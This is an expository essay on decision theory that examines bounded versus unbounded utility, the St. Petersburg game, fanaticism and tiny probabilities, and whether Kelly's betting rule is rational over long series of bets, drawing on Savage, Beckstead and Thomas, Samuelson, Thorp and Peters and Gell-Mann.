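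The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry claims that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms rule out unbounded utility, which is true only if the axioms cover gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. An agent with square-root utility satisfies all four axioms for gambles with finitely many outcomes, but violates continuity if the gambles include a St. Petersburg game with prizes large enough to make the game's expected utility infinite. Continuity requires some mixture of 1 dollar and the game to be exactly as good as 2 dollars. But a mixture with any chance of playing the game is better than 2 dollars, and a mixture with no chance is just 1 dollar, which is worse.

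### Savage's unexpected ceiling

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from axioms about an agent's preferences. Savage and Peter Fishburn later discovered that these axioms force utility to be bounded, as Wakker recounts in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993). Kenneth Arrow found the same for a similar set of axioms.

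The St. Petersburg game shows why utility must be bounded for Savage's agent, which has to rank every possible act, meaning every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, one of these acts is a St. Petersburg game G with infinite expected utility, which the agent prefers to any sure outcome. The agent must also prefer G⁺, the same game with one prize improved, to G, because G⁺ sometimes does better and never does worse.

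But Savage also assumes that if one act is at least as good as every outcome of a second act, it is at least as good as the second act itself. Every outcome of G⁺ is finite, so G is better than each of them. G must therefore be at least as good as G⁺, which contradicts the first conclusion.

Wakker mainly blames Savage's demand for completeness, which requires the agent to rank all acts, including those with infinite expected utility. Wakker knows of no sensible way to do this.

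### A contradiction without a utility function

A similar contradiction follows from three assumptions about how the agent ranks lotteries, even if no utility function represents the agent's preferences. The first, antisymmetry, is that the agent never prefers lottery A to lottery B and also B to A.

The second assumption, which expresses unbounded utility, is that there is a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless list of better ones, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, each more than twice as good as the last. This means the agent would always give up Xₙ for a gamble between Xₙ₊₁ and X₀ with a 50% chance of each. An agent that values every year of life equally has such preferences if X₀ is immediate death and the others are 1 year of life, 3 years, 9 years and so on.

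Under the third assumption, dominance, replacing every part of a lottery with something the agent prefers produces a lottery the agent prefers to the original, even when the lottery has infinitely many parts.

Now take the lottery

L = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + …

where the fractions are probabilities. Replace X₀ with an even chance of X₀ or X₁, replace X₁ with an even chance of X₀ or X₂, and so on. By the second assumption each replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the agent prefers the new lottery to L. The new lottery is

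½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₃) + …

The new lottery gives X₀ a total probability of ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½, X₁ a probability of ¼, X₂ a probability of ⅛, and so on. It is therefore L itself, so the agent prefers L to L, which antisymmetry forbids.

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker form of dominance leads to the same trouble. It requires only that a lottery be better than a fixed outcome if each of its parts is better, and worse if each part is worse. Suppose a gamble gives utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27, ... with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, .... The contributions to the average are 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875, .... If we group these in pairs from the start, every pair has a negative sum, so the gamble is worse than a fixed outcome with utility 0. But if we leave the first contribution on its own and pair the rest, every part is positive,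 so the gamble is also better than that outcome.

### Timid and reckless agents

These arguments all use gambles with infinitely many outcomes, but choosing whether to bound utility is uncomfortable in finite cases too. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a chain of trades like the one in *The Lifespan Dilemma*. Someone on their deathbed has a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil keeps offering to swap the current ticket for one that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

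Beckstead and Thomas call an agent timid if it refuses one of the swaps however many years the next ticket offers, and reckless if it accepts them all and prefers the last ticket to the first. An agent that prefers each ticket to the one before, but not the last to the first, violates transitivity. Every agent must do one of these three things, because a finite number of small reductions leads from certainty to any positive probability.

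An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Buchak's risk function doesn't change this. Under REU, with ruin at zero utility, a chance p of a prize y has value r(p)u(y). If r(p) = p², a one-in-a-thousand chance is weighted as one in a million, so the agent still prefers the gamble when the prize has more than a million times the utility of the sure thing.

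### What a ceiling costs

Beckstead and Thomas show that refusing a good swap when the prize is already large, which may look prudent, leads to less reasonable refusals. Suppose an agent thinks that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Replacing the first option with a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999 looks like a clear improvement. The next change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998, and the changes continue until the smaller number reaches zero. After a thousand changes, the option is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. To keep its original judgment, the agent must reject at least one of these changes, even though each multiplies the larger number by ten and gives up only a 0.1% chance of saving one more life.

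Near the ceiling, the agent also becomes extremely risk-averse at ordinary odds. In another of their examples, the agent chooses between two bets on a fair coin. Option A gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads but adds one second to the misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is close enough to the ceiling, the agent chooses A. With utility w/(w + 1), where w is years of happiness minus years of misery, the extra second lowers utility about 300 times as much as the extra years raise it.

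The agent's choices can also depend on how many people live in places it can't affect. Suppose w is the number of good lives in the universe, in billions, and a planner with the same utility function must choose between creating one billion for certain and an even chance of creating four billion or none. In an otherwise empty universe, the sure option has the higher expected utility, 0.5 against 0.4. If 100 billion good lives already exist in unreachable galaxies, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 0.99029 against 0.99020.

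This example alone is only weak evidence against bounding utility. Under square-root utility, which is unbounded, the ranking of options also changes with the number of distant lives. A fixed number of distant lives doesn't affect the ranking under CARA utility, even though CARA utility is bounded above.

Beckstead and Thomas have a more extreme case that also applies to CARA. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a distant galaxy contains n lives. Option C would create a trillion times n lives here, but only if that galaxy is inhabited. Option B would create just n lives here, with a trillionth of C's probability, and only if the galaxy is empty. Yet if n is large enough, an agent with a utility ceiling prefers B, because a universe with n distant lives is already too good for C to improve it much.

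An agent whose utility has a ceiling can still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a Utopia whose historians are almost certain that past generations lived well too. If they are right, the world is so close to the ceiling that a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost no utility. The agent may therefore prefer a policy that helps only a few people, and helps them only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true.

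A lower limit on utility causes the reverse problem. An agent near the floor has little left to lose, so it will accept a greater chance of terrible outcomes for a small chance of escape. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially implausible, since each further year of suffering doesn't seem less bad than the one before. An agent whose utility has a ceiling but no floor, as with −1/w, would be safe from the Devil's promises but vulnerable to threats, because it would give up any good outcome to avoid a tiny chance of something bad enough.

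### How high should the ceiling be?

An agent can delay most of these drawbacks if its utility approaches the upper bound more slowly as its wealth grows. Suppose its utility is w/(w + c), where w is its wealth. The worked example used c = 1. With a larger c, the agent is almost risk-neutral about ordinary sums and becomes very cautious only when it is extremely rich. The table shows how an agent that starts with a wealth of 1 responds if the Devil keeps offering a 90% chance of doubling its wealth and never raises the prize.

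| c | Rounds the agent plays | Chance of ruin | Wealth at which no prize justifies a 10% risk of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 19.0% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 71.8% | 9,000 |
| 1 million | 22 | 90.2% | 9 million |
| 1 trillion | 42 | 98.8% | 9 trillion |

All four agents have bounded utility, so none is certain to be ruined, but the last one is almost certain to be. Making the agent safer requires a smaller c, which also makes it start refusing enormous gains at lower levels of wealth. Van der Rijt's theorem distinguishes bounded from unbounded utility functions, but it doesn't determine where the bound should be. For an agent that fears the Devil, the choice of c may matter more than whether utility is bounded at all.

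### What having no ceiling costs

Recklessness leads to paradoxes like those in Savage's system, even without expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas start from any payoff x₀ and pick x₁ so that a 1/2 chance of it is better than a sure x₀. They then pick x₂ so that a 1/4 chance of it is better than a sure x₁, and so on. A gamble that gives x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4 and so on is better than each of its own outcomes. A reckless agent that reasons transitively must therefore reject one of two principles. The first is that a gamble is at least as good as another if it does at least as well whatever happens. The second is that a gamble is better than another if it is better than each of the other's possible outcomes.

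Recklessness also makes infinite prizes overwhelmingly important. A reckless agent will give up any sure finite good for a tiny chance of some larger finite one. An infinite good is better still, so the agent must also prefer the same tiny chance of an infinite good to the sure one. Jacob Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that infinite goods would then dominate practical decisions, because nobody can be completely certain that they are impossible. The agent would base its choices on slight differences in how likely each option is to produce one.

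Philosophers now often call recklessness "fanaticism", and several defend it. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that rejecting it may require people to make judgements they know they would reverse if they learned more. This is a weak objection to bounded expected utility, because if an agent with bounded utility would choose the same option whatever it learned, it also chooses that option beforehand. The objection applies better to Lin, whose utility is unbounded. She set out to swap her ticket even though she would refuse the swap whatever result she learned.

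Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, gives a newer argument that concerns only rescues. A boat can head for a small island with one person on it, which it is sure to reach, or for a large island with four people, which it has a one-in-three chance of reaching. Suppose first that nobody knows who is on which island, and each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Heading for the small island gives everyone a 3/15 chance of being saved, while heading for the large island gives everyone a 4/15 chance, so the large island is the better choice.

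In the outbreak, an argument from each patient's chances failed if particular patients knew that the safe response would save them. Kowalczyk solves this problem with a principle of impartiality, which says that saving one group is as good as saving another of the same size. Learning the names on each island doesn't change how many people either choice would save in calm or stormy water, so choosing the large island is still better. If there are n people on the small island and m on the large one, and the probability of reaching the large one is p, the argument favours the large island whenever pm is greater than n. This rules out an upper bound on the value of saving lives.

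Kowalczyk acknowledges that his principles conflict when the number of people has no limit. In his example, people stand in an infinite row. The first plan saves the first person with probability 1/3, the first two with probability 2/9, the first four with probability 4/27, and so on. The second plan has the same probabilities, but saves the second person, or the next two, or the next four, and so on. The first person is certain to be saved under the first plan and certain to die under the second, and everyone else is twice as likely to be saved under the first. Yet if the same random event decides both outcomes, the plans always save equally many people, so impartiality makes them equally good. The expected number of people saved is infinite under each plan, like the expected payoff of the St. Petersburg game.

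A defender of fanaticism can restrict the principles to finite cases. Whether that is reasonable depends on the reasons for accepting them. Someone who thinks that giving everyone a better chance is always an improvement has no obvious reason to make an exception for infinite cases.

Tarsney (2026) argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and excludes only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and of its opposite. His view therefore allows an agent to have bounded utility but doesn't require it. He also thinks that in real circumstances, any minimally rational view must very often rank options by expected value.

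### Limiting the gambles

Another response is to keep utility unbounded but exclude gambles like the St. Petersburg game, as Wakker does in extending Savage's theorem. His agent must satisfy Savage's other axioms but needs to rank only acts with finite expected utility. The prizes in a single gamble can still be arbitrarily large, as long as their probabilities fall fast enough.

Wakker tests a gamble by capping its prizes. The gamble passes if the loss in expected utility can be made as small as we like by raising the cap. For example, a gamble that yields n units of utility with probability 1/2ⁿ has an expected utility of 2, and capping its prizes at 10 units lowers that by about 0.002. The St. Petersburg game fails because any cap turns its infinite expected utility into a finite one. Wakker translates the test into a condition on preferences called truncation-continuity. With this condition,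 the theory covers the normal distribution and most others that statisticians use.

The restriction has to apply to the agent's beliefs as well as to the bets on offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson's observation that if an agent gives any positive probability to being honestly offered the game, every option that leaves this possibility open has infinite expected utility. Wakker's agent must therefore believe that extremely good outcomes are extremely unlikely, but its preferences don't guarantee that they are.

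Excluding gambles with infinite averages removes the arguments that rely on a single gamble, but not those that rely on a series. Each of the Devil's offers has a finite average, and so does each bet in Pruss's and McGee's series.

### Weakening dominance

A theorist who wants to keep the St. Petersburg game can give up the principle that one gamble is better than another whenever it is better than each of the other's outcomes. The game can then be better than all its prizes without being better than itself. The theorist still has to explain why Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game, which always pays one dollar more, is better than the original when both have infinite averages.

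Colyvan proposes subtracting one game's payoff from the other's for each possible outcome and then averaging the differences, which gives the Petrograd game an advantage of exactly one dollar. But this fails if the prize in each of two gambles is a chance to play the St. Petersburg game, with separate coin tosses for each, because the comparison then requires subtracting one infinite average from another.

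*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) instead gives such gambles infinite expected values of different sizes, using hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite quantities. A 50% chance of playing the game is then worth half as much as playing it, as one would hope. However, the theory violates continuity, because any positive chance of playing is still better than every finite prize. Hyperreal values would help Lin compare tickets, but she would still want to exchange any known result for a fresh ticket, so she would still make the wasted trip.

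### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed treating very improbable outcomes as impossible. He noted that a healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of dying within a day, then about 1 in 10,000, and suggested that everyone may ignore chances that small. In the St. Petersburg game, this leaves only the first 13 results, so the average payoff is about 13 dollars.

A fixed threshold is flawed because every outcome of a gamble can fall below it. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, but some order is bound to come up. Beckstead and Thomas describe an improved version, tail discounting, in which the agent sets aside outcomes so good that the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and outcomes so bad that the chance of doing at least that badly is below it. The agent then compares gambles by their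 averages without these extremes, and uses the extremes only to break ties.

Tail discounting avoids the problem with the cards, but the threshold still has odd effects. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a chance slightly below it of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is never better than a chance slightly above it of creating one. A small chance just above the threshold can still outweigh any sure thing if the prize is large enough.

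Neither version stops an agent from accepting the Devil's offers in Cowen's game, because winning and losing a round are almost equally likely and no sensible threshold removes either. An agent that judged the whole plan in advance using Buffon's threshold would commit to 13 rounds, which it has about 1 chance in 6,300 of surviving, but not to 14, where the chance is about 1 in 12,400. After winning 13 rounds, however, it again has a 51% chance of winning the next one, so it plays on unless it is resolute.

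Ignoring tiny probabilities can even make an agent easier to ruin. Suppose the Devil offers one dollar for accepting a 0.005% chance of losing everything. This chance is below Buffon's threshold, so the agent ignores it and takes the dollar. If the Devil repeats the offer 100,000 times, the agent has a 99.3% chance of ruin. A ceiling on the agent's utility would not help, because the agent ignores the chance of ruin every time.

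## Does a long run of bets make the Kelly stake the rational one?

Capping utility and ignoring tiny probabilities both change how an agent evaluates gambles. Gamblers and investors can protect themselves from ruin more simply, by staking only part of their wealth on each bet. Kelly's rule gives the size of that stake, and many of its supporters think that a long series of bets makes it the right choice whatever the gambler's attitude to risk. If they are right, even an agent with linear, unbounded utility has a reason to bet cautiously.

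### Deriving the stake

Suppose a gambler stakes a fraction f of current wealth on each of a series of even-money bets, winning with probability p and losing with probability q = 1 − p. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After N bets with W wins and L losses, a starting fortune of V₀ has become

V = V₀ × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and dividing by N gives the average growth per bet. By the law of large numbers, the share of wins settles at p and the share of losses at q, so with probability one the growth rate settles at

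G(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f)

G rises with f while p/(1 + f) is greater than q/(1 − f), and peaks where the two are equal, at f = p − q. If the gambler wins 51% of the time, the best stake is 2% of current wealth. When a win pays b times the stake, the same steps give f = p − q/b, which is the average profit per dollar staked, divided by b. With an average profit of 14 cents per dollar, the Kelly stake is 14% at even money but only 2.8% at odds of five to one.

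With a 51% chance of winning at even money, the Kelly stake is 2% of wealth and the growth rate is about 0.0002 per bet, so a typical fortune doubles about every 3,470 bets. After 10,000 bets, the median gambler has about 7.4 times the starting fortune. The mean is about 55 times the starting fortune, because each bet has an expected gain of 2% of the stake, or 0.04% of wealth, and 1.0004 to the power of 10,000 is about 55. Only 16% of gamblers finish above the mean, and another 16% finish with less than they started with.

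Staking more than the Kelly fraction raises the mean but lowers the median. Thorp (1971), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, describes a critical fraction at which G falls back to zero, which is just under 4% for the 51% bet. If a gambler always stakes more than this, their wealth tends to zero with probability one, even though every bet is favourable.

### What Kelly and Breiman proved

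Kelly compared two gamblers who make the same endless series of bets, one staking the fraction p − q of his fortune each time and the other staking a different fixed fraction. With probability one, the first eventually gets ahead and stays ahead, because the average growth of each fortune converges to the value of G for the fraction staked. The proof did not cover gamblers who vary the fraction they stake, for instance by staking a larger fraction after a loss.

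Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, extended the result to them. The central step is easy to check for an even-money bet. Suppose the rival stakes a fraction g on the next bet. A win multiplies the rival's wealth by 1 + g and the Kelly bettor's by 1 + p − q, which equals 2p. A loss multiplies them by 1 − g and 2q. On average, the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's therefore changes by a factor of

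p × (1 + g)/2p + q × (1 − g)/2q = ½(1 + g) + ½(1 − g) = 1

This holds for every g, so no system of varying the stake can raise the average ratio above one. Therefore, if both start with the same amount, the rival never has more than a one-in-ten chance of holding ten times as much as the Kelly bettor. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* extends this kind of result to a much wider class of bets.

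By Breiman's theorem, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to that of any "essentially different" rival tends to infinity with probability one. A rival is essentially different if the amounts by which its bets fall short of the highest possible expected growth in the logarithm of wealth add up to infinity. Someone who stakes 3% for the first thousand bets and then the Kelly stake of 2% has a finite total shortfall, and may stay ahead of the Kelly bettor forever.

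Breiman also proved that no other strategy has a noticeably shorter expected time to reach a distant enough target. In the 51% game, a Kelly bettor takes about 34,500 bets on average to multiply a fortune by a thousand, compared with about 46,000 for someone who stakes 1%.

The theorems do not establish how soon the Kelly bettor will get ahead. After 10,000 bets, someone who stakes 2% has only a 69% chance of being richer than someone who stakes 1%, and that chance reaches 95% only after about 108,000 bets. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reports that the wait can be very long for risky investments but moderate when risk is low.

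Kelly bettors can suffer severe losses even over a long run of bets. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, describes a simulation of 700 bets with an average profit of 14% on each stake, run a thousand times from a starting fortune of 1,000 dollars. The median Kelly bettor finished with 17,269 dollars, but 13% lost money and the unluckiest had 18 dollars left. Among bettors who staked half the Kelly fraction, the median finished with 8,043 dollars, fewer than 5% lost money, and the unluckiest had 145 dollars left.

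### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson accepted the theorem but denied that people should therefore bet by Kelly's rule. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he grants that someone who follows the rule for long enough will almost certainly "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". But he had already objected in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971) that a strategy can almost certainly leave a bettor richer without giving them higher expected utility.

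Linear utility is the clearest counterexample. Staking everything on each bet in the 51% game is Cowen's double or nothing played with money. After 100 bets the bettor is almost certainly broke, but the expected fortune is 7.24 times the starting amount, compared with 1.04 times for the Kelly stake. An agent that values every dollar equally should therefore stake everything, even though a Kelly bettor would almost certainly end up with more money. Adding more bets makes the Kelly bettor even more likely to finish ahead, but it also widens the gap in expected wealth in favor of staking everything.

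Samuelson's example, which Fight Finance reproduces in its teaching notes, is a venture that returns either 2.70 dollars or 30 cents for each dollar invested, with equal probability. An investor who puts everything into it 100 times in a row has an 82% chance of ending up with less than if they had held cash. The average result is still about 4 × 10¹⁷ dollars for each dollar invested.

Agents with less extreme preferences also depart from Kelly's rule. For an agent with constant relative risk aversion γ, the best stake in an even-money game satisfies

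(1 + f)/(1 − f) = (p/q)^(1/γ)

This formula does not include the number of bets. As Thorp notes, the economist Jan Mossin had shown that agents with these utility functions stake the same fraction no matter how many bets remain. The table gives their stakes in the 51% game, with wealth as a multiple of the starting amount.

| Utility function | Best stake | Median wealth after 10,000 bets | Mean wealth | Chance of finishing with less than at the start |
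|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/w (γ = 2) | 1% | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7% |
| ln w (γ = 1) | 2% | 7.4 | 55 | 16% |
| √w (γ = ½) | 4% | 1.0 | About 3,000 | 50% |
| w^0.6 (γ = 0.4) | 5% | 0.08 | About 22,000 | 69% |
| w (γ = 0) | 100% | 0 | About 10⁸⁶ | Almost 100% |

The agent with γ = 0.4 is risk-averse, but if it maximises expected utility over a long series of these favourable bets, it will almost certainly lose nearly everything. Bounded utility doesn't lead an agent to Kelly's rule either. The agent in the first row has bounded utility, and it bets half as much as Kelly recommends, even with a million bets to come.

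Thorp agrees that the inference Samuelson attacked is false and says that he never relied on it. In his view, Kelly's rule is a method for reaching a particular goal, such as almost surely having more money than anyone who invests differently. He thinks this goal suits many institutions and some wealthy families, but not every investor. Ziemba also accepts Samuelson's points as theoretically correct and defends the rule for its results in practice. (He adds that Kelly's rule gives higher expected wealth, but the table shows that larger stakes give more.)

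Samuelson also objected that judging strategies by which is more likely to come out ahead can lead in a circle. Thorp illustrates this with three dice. The first shows 3 on every face, the second has four 4s and two 1s, and the third has two 5s and four 2s. The second die beats the first with probability 2/3, the third beats the second with probability 5/9, and the first beats the third with probability 2/3. Thorp replies that a circle is impossible if "more likely" means "with probability one". After finitely many bets the Kelly bettor's lead is only highly probable, but chaining such comparisons then introduces only a limited error. If A beats B with probability 99% and B beats C with probability 99%, then A beats C with probability at least 98%.

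This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't give the linear agent a reason to adopt Thorp's goal, under which beating a rival by one dollar counts as much as beating it by a billion.

### Does every argument for Kelly assume logarithmic utility?

Supporters of Kelly's rule often say, much as Kelly did, that it is about repeated bets and has nothing to do with logarithmic utility. On this view, the gambler maximises the expected logarithm of wealth because logarithms add up over repeated bets and the law of large numbers applies to sums, whatever value the gambler puts on money. This is true of the theorem, which compares amounts of wealth, not utilities. But the theorem alone does not establish how much the gambler should stake.

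Repetition alone does not make the Kelly stake rational. As in Cowen's game, an agent with linear utility has the same reason to stake everything on each bet in a series as on a single bet.

But later bets can change how much an agent values its present wealth. Suppose a traveller needs 40 dollars for a ticket and has no other use for money. Twenty dollars would normally be useless, but if someone at the station is offering a fair double-or-nothing bet, 20 dollars is as good as a 50% chance of a ticket. Even a long series of later bets does not always push an agent's valuation of wealth towards a logarithm. If it did, Kelly's rule would suit almost everyone. Mossin's result implies that an agent with square-root utility that expects a thousand more bets still values its present wealth by the square root, multiplied by a constant.

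Another argument for the Kelly stake is that an agent should plan for the typical outcome. After many bets, the share of wins is almost certainly close to 51%, and the Kelly stake is best if the share is exactly 51%. But the number of wins can still be far from the expected number. Its standard deviation is 50 after 10,000 bets and 500 after a million. Each extra win in place of a loss multiplies the Kelly bettor's wealth by about 1.04, so winning one standard deviation more bets than expected multiplies wealth by 7.4 after 10,000 bets and by almost 500 million after a million. An agent that cares about average wealth can't ignore differences of this size.

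An agent that chooses the strategy with the highest median ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. Kelly's supporters can answer that their rule does well at other percentiles too. For any percentile and any other fixed stake, the Kelly bettor has more money at that percentile after enough bets. If this were true of every percentile at once, every agent that prefers more money to less would have to follow the rule.

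But no number of bets puts the Kelly bettor ahead at every percentile. After 10,000 bets, the 5th percentile is 0.28 times the starting fortune for the Kelly bettor and 0.87 times for someone who stakes 1%. At the 95th percentile, the Kelly bettor has about 200 times the starting fortune, while someone who stakes 4% has about 700 times. With more bets, the Kelly bettor falls behind only at more extreme percentiles, but still falls behind at some. Cautious agents prefer a smaller stake because they care more about the low extreme, and bold agents prefer a larger one because they care more about the high extreme.

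Some arguments for the rule replace logarithmic utility with another goal. An agent that wants to be richer than a rival, by any margin, has a reason to use the Kelly stake. So does one that wants to reach a distant wealth target in the fewest bets on average. The first goal may be common among fund managers, but rationality doesn't require either.

The Kelly stake can also be defended indirectly. Most people find it sensible and find staking everything on each bet foolish, which suggests that their utility is closer to logarithmic than to linear. This makes Kelly's rule a reasonable rule of thumb for them. But the argument depends on what they already prefer, so it does not apply to an agent that compares the two strategies and prefers to stake everything.

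### Time averages in place of utility

The physicists Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, reject the idea that a theory of gambles should start from utility. They argue that an expected value is the average over many parallel copies of a gambler, but that a person lives through only one sequence of events and so should care about how their wealth grows over time.

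Their main example is a fair coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. Expected wealth rises by 5% per toss, so after 100 tosses it is about 130 times the starting amount. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so the median after 100 tosses is about half a percent of the starting amount. If a person stakes everything on each toss, their wealth shrinks towards zero with probability one. If they stake the Kelly fraction, here a quarter of their wealth, the median after 100 tosses is about 1.9 times the starting amount.

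Peters and Gell-Mann look for a quantity whose average over parallel copies of a person equals its average over one long life, a property they call ergodic. When gains and losses are fixed sums, the change in wealth has this property, so the person should maximise expected wealth. When gains and losses are proportional to wealth, the change in log wealth has it, so the person should maximise expected log wealth. Linear and logarithmic "utility functions" then describe the type of gamble, not the person's psychology. Peters and Gell-Mann see no need to bound either function, and reject Menger's argument that utility must have an upper limit.

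Kelly had noticed the same contrast. A gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and who may not reinvest his winnings should bet the whole dollar on the event with the highest expected return.

The proposal is closer to expected utility theory than it appears. Price and Connaughton (2023), in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, point out that maximising growth is the same as maximising expected utility with a utility function determined by the type of gamble. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* acknowledges that its solution is mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's logarithm, but objects that utility is arbitrary and that people can use it to justify reckless behaviour.

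A defender of expected utility can reply that the coin example counts only against maximising expected wealth. An agent with logarithmic utility also refuses to put everything into the gamble. An agent with linear utility accepts, and it can do so knowing that it will probably lose nearly everything, so the time average gives it no new information.

The logarithm also enters through the choice to measure success by the rate at which wealth multiplies rather than the amount gained, and that choice needs a defence. It treats a rise from one dollar to two as equal to a rise from a million to two million. Someone who thinks the second rise is a million times better has no reason to accept that measure. Samuelson's objection therefore applies here as well. The time average describes what happens with probability one in an endless series of bets, but an agent facing a finite series can care about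 outcomes with probability below one.

Single decisions are another difficulty. Peters and Gell-Mann say that their method gives little insight into a gamble outside any sequence, and they consider such gambles unrealistic because every gamble affects what a person can do next. But most important choices, such as whether to start a war or sell a house, don't belong to an obvious series of similar choices, and the recommended choice can depend on which series the agent imagines.

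Suppose a person with 100 dollars can repeatedly take Samuelson's lunch bet, a coin toss that wins 200 dollars or loses 100. If the person can go into debt, wealth grows by 50 dollars per toss in the long run, so the rule for fixed sums is to accept. If play stops at zero, the person has a 50% chance of ruin on the first toss and a 62% chance of ruin at some point. Peters and Gell-Mann regard fixed sums as an unrealistic model, partly because it ignores the special position of zero wealth. But the person still needs a way to compare a 38% chance of unlimited growth with a 62% chance of ruin. A rule based on a growth rate that holds with probability one can't make that comparison.

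There is some evidence that people adapt to the type of gamble. In an experiment reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, participants chose roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gains and losses were proportional to wealth, and roughly as if they had linear utility when gains and losses were fixed sums. Standard economic models assume that a person's utility function stays the same, so the result challenges them as descriptions of behaviour, but it doesn't show that someone who fails to adapt is irrational. In simulations, Price and Connaughton found that different risk attitudes become harder to tell apart as wealth increases, because the agents start to make the same choices.

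### Histories that almost never happen

Samuelson showed by example that very unlikely outcomes can decide what an expected utility maximiser should do. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, work out which outcomes these are. (The co-author is Larry Samuelson, not Paul.)

Their investor chooses a plan once, such as keeping 70% of current wealth in shares, and cares only about wealth after T periods. In the simplest case each period is either good or bad, and final wealth depends only on the share of good periods, not on their order. If a share x of the periods are good and the plan's average growth is then g(x), final wealth is e^(g(x)T). The probability that the share is close to x is roughly e^(−I(x)T), where I(x) is zero for the share that the law of large numbers predicts and positive for any other. With constant relative risk aversion γ, the utility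 of the final wealth has a size proportional to e^((1−γ)g(x)T). Multiplying probability by utility shows how much each share of good periods contributes to expected utility:

e^([(1−γ)g(x) − I(x)]T)

When T is large, the share with the largest exponent outweighs all the others together. After 1,000 periods, for example, a share with an exponent of 0.03 per period contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with an exponent of 0.02. The investor can therefore plan for the share with the largest exponent alone.

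If γ is below one, 1 − γ is positive, and the decisive share of good periods is higher than the investor should expect. If γ is above one, utility is negative and falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so the decisive share is lower than the investor should expect. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), and only then, the investor plans for the share that will almost certainly occur.

In the 51% game, the mean wealth of a bettor who uses the Kelly stake comes mostly from histories in which 52% of the bets win. The chance of winning at least 52% of the bets is about 2% after 10,000 bets. After a million bets, the chance is below 1 in 10⁸⁸, but such histories still account for most of the mean.

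Eden and colleagues also show that every investor with constant relative risk aversion chooses the Kelly portfolio for some distorted set of probabilities. In the earlier table, where the coin wins 51% of the time, the agent with utility −1/w stakes 1%, which is the Kelly stake for a coin that wins 50.5% of the time. The square-root agent bets as if the coin won 52% of the time, and the linear agent as if it always won, though all three know the true probability.

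Such investors therefore gain little from information. An investor with a long enough horizon would not give up any fixed part of the growth rate, however small, to learn the exact share of good periods in advance, because the investor's plan already suits the only share that matters much to its expected utility.

Investors can also have utility that is unbounded in both directions, so that they hope for enormous wealth and dread ruin. Eden and colleagues give the example u(w) = w − 1/w, which is close to linear for large fortunes and close to −1/w for small ones. Their investor splits its wealth between cash and a stock. Each period, cash loses 3%, while the stock has a 95% chance of gaining 10% and a 5% chance of losing 80%.

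A risk-neutral investor would put everything into the stock. Over 100 periods, the average of w would then be about 211 times the starting amount, but the average of 1/w would be about 47,000, so expected utility would be hugely negative. The histories behind the second number have a crash in about 22% of the periods, although the expected figure is 5%. The chance of at least 22 crashes in 100 periods is about 4 in a billion. With a long horizon, the best single plan is to hold about 87% in the stock, the highest share at which fear of such histories does not outweigh hope. (An investor with logarithmic utility would hold 82%, and one with utility −1/w would hold 51%.)

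An observer would find this investor puzzling. Holding only the stock makes wealth grow with probability one, and the investor acts almost as if it were risk-neutral at every level of wealth it is likely to reach, yet it is cautious because of losses that almost never happen.

The investor can do much better by splitting its money into two funds at the start and never moving money between them. One fund holds only the stock, and the other keeps 51% of its money in it. The first makes the investor rich if crashes are rare, and the second keeps it from losing nearly everything if they are frequent. With half the money in each, expected utility after 100 periods is above 100, compared with about 30 for the best single plan. An investor that fears ruin therefore has a reason to protect a reserve, and can then take full risk with the rest.

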